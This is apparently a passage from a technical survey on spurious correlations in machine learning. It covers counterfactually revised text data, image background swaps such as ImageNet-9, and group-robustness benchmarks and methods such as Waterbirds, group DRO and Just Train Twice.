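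Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an account of when this helps. Suppose that an intended feature *x*₁ and a spurious feature *x*₂ share a common cause, and that the label depends only on *x*₁. A linear regression that sees *x*₁ exactly gives *x*₂ no weight. But if it sees *x*₁ with some measurement error, *x*₂ becomes useful for filling in what the error hides. When the effects and the other variances all equal 1 and the error has variance *v*, the weights are

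weight on *x*₁ = 3 / (3 + 2*v*)

weight on *x*₂ = *v* / (3 + 2*v*)

With no error these are 1 and 0, and with *v* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network's imperfect representation of a text has the same effect as measurement error. If so, revision should help because it removes the link between *x*₂ and the label, so *x*₂ doesn't help predict the label no matter how badly the model measures *x*₁.

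They admit that this explanation is speculative, but it predicts that replacing the edited words in the training data with random words should hurt a model, especially on data from other sources. Replacing the unedited words should do less harm there, or even help. They tested this by training on IMDb film reviews and testing on Yelp reviews of businesses. The SVM lost 28.7 points on Yelp when all the edited words were replaced, but gained 1.5 when all the unedited words were replaced, although the second change destroyed far more of the text. BERT lost 31.4 points without the edited words and 13.6 without the unedited ones, so it also depended less on the unedited words. The pattern disappeared when an automatic method chose the important words, which suggests that the workers' edits had identified something that the automatic methods missed.

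### What happens when edits are incomplete

This account assumes that the edits change every intended feature. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, asked what happens when they don't. In their setup, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The intended features have mean *y*μ_r and the spurious features have mean *y*μ_s, both with random noise. They fit a linear model to the label by least squares.

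An *edit vector* is the amount that a revision adds to an example's features in order to change its label from *y* to −*y*. The ideal edit vector is

(−2*y*μ_r, 0).

An example with label *y* has intended features around *y*μ_r, so subtracting 2*y*μ_r moves them to −*y*μ_r, the average for the other label. The second entry is zero because an ideal edit does not change the spurious features. Those features then have the same values under both labels, and the fitted model gives them zero weight.

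Now take the smallest case that shows the problem, with two intended features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one spurious feature, *s*. Each equals the label plus independent noise with variance 1. In the original data, the average square of each feature is 2, and the average product of any two features, or of a feature and the label, is 1. For *x*₁, the least-squares condition is

2*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*ₛ = 1,

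and the other two conditions have the same form, so every weight is 1/4.

After ideal revisions are added, *s* has an average product of zero with the label and with each intended feature. The condition for *x*₁ becomes 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, which gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ weights of 1/3 and *s* a weight of 0. But if the workers edit only *x*₁, then *x*₂ keeps its value when the label changes, just as *s* does. The condition for *x*₁ becomes 2*w*₁ = 1, and the model gives zero weight to both *x*₂ and *s*, because nothing in the training data distinguishes an intended feature that nobody edited from a spurious one.

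The table gives the accuracy that follows from these weights when the link between *s* and the label stays the same, disappears or reverses.

| Training data | Weights on *x*₁, *x*₂, *s* | Link unchanged | Link gone | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| With ideal revisions | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| With revisions of *x*₁ only | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

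Revisions that change only part of the intended signal still protect the model when the shortcut reverses. But if the shortcut merely stops working, the model does worse than it would have without revisions, because it has lost a good feature along with the shortcut. Whether revisions help therefore depends on how much of the intended signal the workers edited and how badly the shortcut fails in the new setting.

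Joshi and He also prove a general version, in which incomplete revision increases the model's error whenever the edited features carry less than a certain share of the intended signal. They put this threshold at 0.767, but their proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited features, both of which depend on the label. Including that correlation lowers the threshold to 0.5, so the conclusion still holds, but under a narrower condition.

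To look for the same effect in real text, they sorted the SNLI revisions by type, such as inserting words or changing a negation. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 original pairs and 700 revisions of a single type. For comparison, they trained a model on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
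| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions or replaced words helped with the same type of edit and hurt with the others, as the model predicts. Training on replaced phrases did better, probably because that category covers many kinds of change. The negation test has only 80 items, so its figures are rough. The harm mostly disappeared when revisions made up 10% of a larger training set, presumably because the ordinary examples kept the other features useful.

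### Results on other datasets

For sentiment, the gains carry over to text from other sources. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues trained four types of classifier on either the combined IMDb data or an equal number of original reviews, then tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Training on the combined data gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon, from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp and from 72.6% to 82.8% on tweets.

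For natural language inference, the gains mostly disappear. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and revised pairs and tested it on MultiNLI, which covers genres that SNLI lacks. It did better than RoBERTa trained on only the 1,700 original pairs, but no better than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. New pairs may have helped as much as revisions because they are more varied. The combined set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

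Revision can also strengthen a shortcut. Huang and colleagues found that RoBERTa did worse on the challenge set that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis when trained on the combined data than when trained on even the 1,700 originals alone. Joshi and He found a likely cause. Among revised pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, the share labeled "contradiction" was even higher than in the originals. Workers who needed a contradiction had often added "no" or "not", as the original SNLI writers had. On the same challenge set, accuracy was 49.6% after training on revised data and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs.

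The effect of revisions also depends on the amount of data and the model. In Joshi and He's experiments, revisions improved accuracy on MultiNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary pairs did better. With the full revised set, BERT scored 60.2%, about the same as the 59.7% it got from ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0%, compared with 73.8% from ordinary pairs. A model with more pretraining may already be able to learn the intended features from ordinary data, in which case revisions help it less and their lack of variety hurts it more.

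Even if a revision is no better than a new example, it might still be worth buying if it is cheaper. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this with BoolQ, the collection of yes-or-no questions. Let *r* be the cost of a revision as a fraction of the cost of a new question, and let each group contain *c* questions, one new and the rest revised. Then *C* groups cost

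*C* × (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*).

They estimated that a new question costs $0.60 and a revision $0.20, so *r* is 1/3. A group of one new question and three revisions then costs as much as two new questions, and a budget for 1,500 new questions buys 3,000 questions in such groups. Training on the larger set gave better results on Gardner and colleagues' expert edits of BoolQ and on another reading-comprehension dataset. The advantage held as long as a revision cost no more than about 60% as much as a new question. When the two cost the same, the revisions gave no clear advantage. Joshi and He cite another study that found the two costs to be similar.

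One plausible reason revision worked better for sentiment than for inference is that words like "excellent" and "awful" express the same opinion about a film, a restaurant or a toaster, so even a limited set of edits covers much of what a sentiment classifier needs elsewhere. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a number, a place, a verb or who did what to whom, and workers looking for the quickest edit will leave many of these untouched. Joshi and He found some support for this explanation. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when they included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed.

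### Revisions written by machines

Software could supply more revisions, and more varied ones, than crowd workers can, but early attempts went badly. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tried four style-transfer programs, which rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. Training on the original reviews plus the programs' output beat training on the original reviews plus the same number of ordinary reviews in only 8 of 48 comparisons.

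Later methods did better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) allowed looser rewriting than a minimal edit, and training on its revisions gave better results than training on the crowd workers' revisions on most sentiment tests from other sources. The crowd workers' revisions still worked better for tests that people had written by the same method. The right number of revisions to add is hard to predict. In *CREST* (2023), adding machine-written revisions equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every outside dataset, but accuracy started to fall when the proportion reached 85%.

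More recent work uses general-purpose language models to revise the examples. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first searched SNLI for two-word phrases that give away the label. For example, "Nobody is" appears in 1,784 hypotheses, all labelled as contradictions. He then had GPT-5 mini rewrite the premises of pairs containing such phrases so that a different label became correct, and kept a revision only if two language models approved it. This produced 14,631 revisions for training, compared with 6,664 in the crowd workers' training set for SNLI.

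He started with ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, already trained on SNLI, and fine-tuned it on only the revisions and their originals. Its consistency on 468 pairs of original and revised items rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, randomly resampled for each pass through the data, kept that accuracy at 88.4% with the same gain in consistency.

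But the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so the result has the same weakness as the first cross-evaluations with crowd workers. The evaluation also left out MultiNLI and HANS, where the earlier revisions had failed to help. GPT-5 mini never wrote a revision whose correct label was "neutral", so a model that can recognize GPT-5 mini's writing could rule out one of the three labels. *SALAD* (2025), which trains a model to treat an original and its label-changing revision as dissimilar, likewise uses only edits between entailment and contradiction.

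When a model edits inference pairs, it can accidentally change their label to neutral. For *UNMASK*, a reviewer checked 100 machine-written edits that were supposed to remove a shortcut without changing the label. The label was still correct for 49 of 50 online comments but only 45 of 50 inference pairs, and the errors were mostly slight shifts from entailment or contradiction to neutral. These edits were used to test a model, but similar errors in training data would teach it wrong labels.

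*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favor the better ones. Reward models often learn shortcuts such as preferring longer answers. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash identify the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of those qualities.

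Such a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. In Joshi and He's model, the spurious part of the edit vector is then not zero, so the reward model can learn the shortcut from the revised pair along with the intended feature. To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues also matched pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labeled each pair as a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so the reward model has to learn that the remaining differences in length and style don't matter.

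With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, one version of the reward model chose the better answer 87.8% of the time on RewardBench, which was not the source of the training data. Ordinary training gave 81.2%, and an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons gave 82.5%. Training on the rewritten answers without ties did worse than every version that included ties.

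## Swapping image backgrounds

A background swap keeps the object in a photograph and replaces everything around it. The correct label stays the same, so a classifier that relies on the object should give the same answer. Crowd workers who revised film reviews did the opposite, changing the part of the text that should decide the label and leaving the rest alone.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a set of such swaps called ImageNet-9. They grouped many of ImageNet's narrow classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs.

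ImageNet provides a rectangle around the object in many of its photographs. The researchers removed everything inside that rectangle to make two of the background-only variants. They used GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its surroundings, for variants that needed the object's exact outline, and deleted bad cutouts from the test set by hand. They avoided programs that fill in missing parts of a picture, because one might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect.

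The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on each variant. The model was trained on unaltered photographs of the same nine classes, with about four times as many images as the ImageNet-9 training set. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
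| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a photograph of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a photograph of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a photograph of the next class on the list | 71.2% |

The network correctly classified 43.6% of images with no visible object, so backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. Some of that accuracy may come from the hole where the object was. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background-only images, probably because the size of the hole is a clue to the class.

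### The background gap

Background-only scores measure cue sensitivity. They don't show whether a network relies on the background when the object is there too. For that, Xiao and colleagues define

background gap = accuracy on same-class swaps − accuracy on random-class swaps.

For the network in the table, the gap is 89.9 − 75.6, or 14.3 percentage points.

It might seem more natural to compare the random-class swaps with the original photographs. But cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could cause mistakes whatever the new background shows. Same-class swaps have these flaws too, so they largely cancel out in the subtraction. Two copies of ResNet-50 show how much this matters:

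| Training data | Original | Same-class swaps | Random-class swaps | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

Compared with the original photographs, the ImageNet-trained network loses 13.9 points on same-class swaps, so most of its loss on random-class swaps comes from the cutting and pasting, or from losing the object's original background. The two networks' similar losses on random-class swaps (19.9 and 20.7 points) therefore don't show that they depend equally on backgrounds.

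The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points across five trained on the smaller nine-class dataset. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. ImageNet has more classes and more photographs, but varying each factor separately did not have much effect on the gap.

The gap probably understates the effect of a wrong background, because about one in nine random-class backgrounds comes from the right class by chance, and some same-class backgrounds don't suit the object, such as an ocean from a seabird photo placed behind a land bird. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses these variants, comparing the two swaps image by image and keeping only pairs with the same object in the same position. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses them to audit 24 off-the-shelf classifiers.

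Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 networks on ImageNet photographs with the object covered in white. ResNet-18, the weakest network they list, named the right class on 0.9% of them, and the strongest did so on 5.9%. The stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. A stronger network can therefore extract more information from the background and still depend on it less when the object is visible.

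### Worst-case backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the background that would most impair the network's recognition of each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's.

The 87.5% figure is high partly because the search tried so many backgrounds. Suppose a network classifies an object on 1,000 different backgrounds, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of misleading it. At least one will then mislead it 86% of the time, even though the network is right on 99.8% of the images. Real backgrounds are less uniform. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, but most insect backgrounds rarely had this effect. The 87.5% figure matters if an adversary can choose the background, but the background gap is a better guide to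 how much a network typically relies on backgrounds.

The worst case is much milder if all objects in a class must share one kind of background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, assigned each of eight kinds of object to a different kind of background, such as trucks to the sea. He used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest assignment, then tested it on other classifiers with new photographs. These classifiers averaged 43.7% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for random assignments. The averages cover only the 14 test classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when he pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, so pasting alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

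The average combines very different results for different classes. Accuracy on airplanes was about 23 points lower with building backgrounds than with random ones, while accuracy on cars was slightly higher with cloud backgrounds than with random ones. In the group of classifiers used to choose the assignment, no background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points compared with plain gray, but buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points and clouds lowered it by 4.

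### When the background is legitimate evidence

Xiao and colleagues report that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images. It classified these images correctly in their original version but not with a background from a random class. The figure is probably too high because it treats the random swap as a test of the object alone. The network's accuracy was 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% with a new background from the same class and 53.6% with one from a random class. Swapping the background therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points even when the class still matched, and using a random class lowered it by another 20. The share of images that needed a background of the right class is probably closer to 20%.

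Conversely, in only about 3% of images, the original background misled a network that could otherwise recognize the object. The background in ordinary photographs therefore helped far more often than it hurt. People also use context, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. Sehwag and colleagues note that a network that answers correctly from the background alone could be using either useful context or a bias in the dataset.

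The earlier example of cows and camels shows when a classifier should rely on context. Suppose the two animals are equally common, with 95% of cows on grass and 95% of camels on sand. Grass is 19 times as likely with a cow as with a camel. If an animal is too blurred to identify, using the ground raises a classifier's accuracy from 50% to 95%. But if the animal's appearance favors "camel" by 10,000 to 1, a grass background only reduces the odds to about 526 to 1, so the classifier should still answer "camel".

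If a classifier weighed the object and the background correctly, changing the background would seldom change its answer about a clearly visible object. Xiao and colleagues point out that people can recognize the objects in most ImageNet photographs, and they infer that the networks depend on backgrounds more than people do. The background gap doesn't show whether the networks give backgrounds too much weight or get less information from the objects than people do.

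The calculation also assumes that the 95% link holds where people use the classifier. In a zoo, where any animal might stand on any ground, the background would not help identify even a blurred animal, and relying on it would be a shortcut. Whether context is legitimate evidence therefore depends on where people will use the classifier and what its designers want it to recognize.

Ignoring backgrounds may reduce a network's accuracy only slightly. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on random-class swaps, its background gap fell from about 20 points to zero, and its accuracy on original photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. But a network trained on same-class swaps, where the background was still informative, scored only 75.0% on the originals. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on cut-and-pasted images, and less than 2 points from losing the background as a clue.

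### Generated backgrounds and newer models

In ImageNet-9, a background is either right or wrong for an object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less related to the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, used a program to fill the gaps, and checked each result by eye. They then pasted in cutouts from 918 ImageNet classes and tested 35 vision models on about 954,000 combinations.

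To measure how far apart two classes are, they used the last layer of a trained classifier, which has a list of weights for each class. If *u* and *v* are the lists for two classes, the distance between the classes is

1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. Each background was assigned the class of the object originally in it, so a bird on a background from a photograph of another bird would count as close, and a television on the same background as distant.

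Every model became less accurate as the distance increased, losing 9 to 19 points (14.5 on average) between the closest and most distant combinations. The drop was still about 10 points after Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the object's position and size and for the overall difficulty of each cutout and background. The 35 models include CLIP, so training on captions does not remove the effect, but none is newer than about 2023.

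The result depends on how the researchers define distance. Distances based on WordNet and on CLIP's representation of the class names gave differently shaped curves. Nobody has tested whether the classifiers' distances match people's sense of which objects belong together. Among the backgrounds, natural scenes caused most of the decline, while some human-made settings, such as rooms and roads, made distant objects easier to recognize. Natural scenes may create stronger expectations because they look more alike.

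*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenCLIP with a diffusion classifier, which uses an image generator to classify images. The diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, has the generator predict that noise given each possible label, and outputs the label that gives the smallest error. Both models were tested on ImageNet-B, an existing dataset of photographs with regenerated or altered backgrounds, and on an added version with no background. The table shows accuracy on 20 classes.

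| Background | OpenCLIP | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 91.4% |
| Generated from the class name | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| Altered to clash in color | 92.0% | 76.8% |
| Altered to clash in texture | 90.1% | 72.4% |
| Removed | 97.1% | 81.3% |

Removing the background lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by less than half a point, but a clashing texture lowered it by 7 points. The diffusion classifier lost 10 points without a background and 19 with a clashing texture. Fathi and colleagues attribute these drops to its scoring rule, which adds up errors over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object. Backgrounds generated from the class name play a role similar to same-class swaps. They raised both models' accuracy above the original level, perhaps because the generator drew details typical of the class.

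CLIP is much weaker when the object is a person and the task is to name an action. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested it on single frames from videos that put a person doing one action on the background of a different action. CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of cases and the background's in 15.1%. About four-fifths of its answers matched neither, and 78% of the rest matched the background. Many actions are hard to identify without seeing movement, so the background may have been the clearer evidence.

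A model told to ignore the background may still use it. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) gave this instruction to Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 2025 vision-language model. They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The model was 86.5% accurate overall but 70.6% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Some of that difference may come from birds that are hard to classify on any background.

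Training on swapped backgrounds had a larger effect. Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 only on birds whose backgrounds matched their type, and it scored 33.4% on the worst combination of bird type and background. They then marked the bird in 287 photographs, trained a second network to find the birds in the rest, and used the cutouts to swap backgrounds in the training images. This raised the worst-combination score to about 92%, although the original training photographs contained no bird on the wrong background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also exceeded 90% without such examples by using synthetic images to train a representation that varies little with the background.

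## Benchmarks that divide data into groups by label and spurious attribute

Waterbirds, the dataset that Roder and Schweighofer used, is the best-known benchmark of a type that needs no edited pairs. For each example, the designers record the correct label and a *spurious attribute*, a feature spuriously correlated with the label. Each combination of label and attribute is a group, and researchers score a model on each group separately. This method also works for data that would be hard to edit, such as photographs of faces.

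### The four groups of Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds from cutouts of birds, labeling seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. *ExMap* (2024) gives the number of training images in each group:

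| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The counts add up to 4,795, and 5% of each type of bird is on the wrong background, as Sagawa and colleagues intended.

A model that gets all 56 waterbirds on land wrong and everything else right has a training accuracy of 4,739 / 4,795, or 98.8%. A model that ignores the bird and goes by the background still gets 95.0%. *Worst-group accuracy* exposes both models:

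worst-group accuracy = the lowest of the accuracies on the individual groups

Both models score 0%. Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on a model's overall accuracy if the proportions of the groups change but the images within each group stay similar, because an average can't be lower than its lowest component.

In the test set, half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds are on each background, so that the rare groups have enough images to score. When researchers report average accuracy, they usually weight each group by its share of the training data. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 that correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. The weighted average is 97.3%, but a plain average over the test images would be about 86%.

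Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be slightly too low because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on each of four groups of 100 test images, the lowest of the four scores would average about 87%.

### Three other group benchmarks

**CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

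Researchers can turn **MultiNLI** into a group benchmark by recording whether each hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of these words gives six groups. In Sagawa and colleagues' version, the smallest group is entailments with a negation word, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples.

**CivilComments** consists of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. The spurious attributes are mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

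Liu and colleagues reported the accuracy of ordinarily trained models on every group, and the MultiNLI results fit the suspected shortcut. BERT correctly classified 94.5% of contradictions with a negation word and 77.0% of those without. It was less accurate on neutral pairs with a negation word (67.9%) than on those without one (81.8%).

The results for CivilComments fit less well, because BERT's main weakness was missing toxic comments. It was right on at least 82% of harmless comments for seven of the eight identities, but on only 57% to 75% of toxic comments for all eight. A model that treated the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity should do worst on harmless comments that mention one. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, likewise see no obvious spurious correlation in CivilComments and describe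 its groups as extremely unequal in size.

### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. In Waterbirds, 56 images out of 4,795 have little effect on that average. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead looks for the parameters *θ* that minimize the largest group loss:

minimize over *θ*: the maximum over groups *g* of *L_g*(*θ*)

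Here *L_g*(*θ*) is the average loss on group *g*. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight *q_g*. At each step, it computes the loss on an example from group *g* and makes the change

*q_g* ← *q_g* × exp(*η* × loss),

where *η* sets the speed of adjustment. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and updates the model by an amount proportional to *q_g*. A group with a high loss therefore gains influence until the model does better on it.

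With the usual training settings, this made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. A large network can memorize its whole training set, including the rare groups, so every group's loss approaches zero and group DRO has little left to improve. As with the memorized exceptions in Puli and colleagues' linear model, fitting those training examples doesn't ensure that the network classifies new ones correctly.

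Group DRO worked much better when the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Settings | Ordinary, training images | Group DRO, training images | Ordinary, test images | Group DRO, test images |
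|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training much worse. A network that can't memorize the exceptions has to get some images wrong, and the average loss is lowest if those images come from the rare groups. After early stopping, the ordinary network had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, so it was classifying images almost entirely by background.

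Accuracy also drops more between training and test images for small groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy dropped 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's size and *C* is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

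A simpler method is to draw training examples from every group equally often. With tuned settings, this gave 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, lower than both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Equal sampling fixes the groups' weights in advance, even if some groups are harder to learn than others.

### Just Train Twice

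Group DRO requires someone to record the spurious attribute of every training example. Just Train Twice, or JTT, uses the mistakes of an ordinary model instead:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on the same data, with each listed example repeated many times.

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues trained the initial model for 60 passes through the data and made 100 copies of each example it misclassified. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses. The group DRO results come from Sagawa and colleagues, except those on CivilComments.

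| Benchmark | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT got most of the benefit of group DRO on three benchmarks and about half of it on MultiNLI, but somewhat reduced average accuracy. On CivilComments, balancing the two labels worked about as well as group DRO, which is more evidence that rare labels are the main difficulty there.

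The list of mistakes for Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the list. About half of it was waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the initial model misclassified these because waterbirds are only 23% of the training images. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT works partly by correcting the imbalance between the two labels. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group gave 86.0%, so accuracy apparently depends on how much weight each group gets, not on which of its images get it.

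### Which group labels each method needs

Developers also choose settings, such as when to stop training, by comparing models on a validation set separate from the training and test data. If they choose the model with the best worst-group accuracy, they need group labels for the validation set too.

| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | Not required, but used for the results above |
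| JTT | No | Yes |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes |

Without those validation labels, JTT loses its advantage. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are below the table's scores for ordinary training, which they had tuned for worst-group accuracy.

The validation set can be small. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Labeling the groups is the harder requirement, because someone has to suspect the shortcut first. The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful because it has as many birds on the wrong background as on the right one. Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing settings would be harder with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

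Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the groups aren't exactly right. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. This produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

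Some later methods need no group labels. Qiao and colleagues list published results for one called SELF, which uses disagreements between two models to find a more balanced set of examples, then retrains only the network's last layer on them. SELF's worst-group accuracy is higher than group DRO's on Waterbirds (93.0%) but lower on CelebA (83.9%) and MultiNLI (70.7%).

### Benchmarks disagree about the best method

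Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that methods that do well on one group benchmark often do not do well on others. DFR, which also retrains only the last layer, was the best of them on Waterbirds but the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracies on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

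Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **Ordinary training fails.** An ordinarily trained model should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Methods get different scores.** If every method has about the same worst-group accuracy, the benchmark can't help anyone choose between them.
- **Similar benchmarks agree.** Two benchmarks on which a spurious correlation causes similar difficulty should rank methods similarly.

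To apply the last criterion, they need to measure that difficulty. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, so that the shortcut is less useful. They then calculate

*K* = log(*P*_reweighted / *P*_ordinary),

where each *P* is the probability that a model gives to the correct labels in the worst test group. A high *K* means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the shortcut was probably a major cause of the errors. The agreement score in the next table measures how quickly two benchmarks' agreement declines as their values of *K* move apart. A valid benchmark should have a clearly positive score. The two spreads are standard deviations, in percentage points.

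| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
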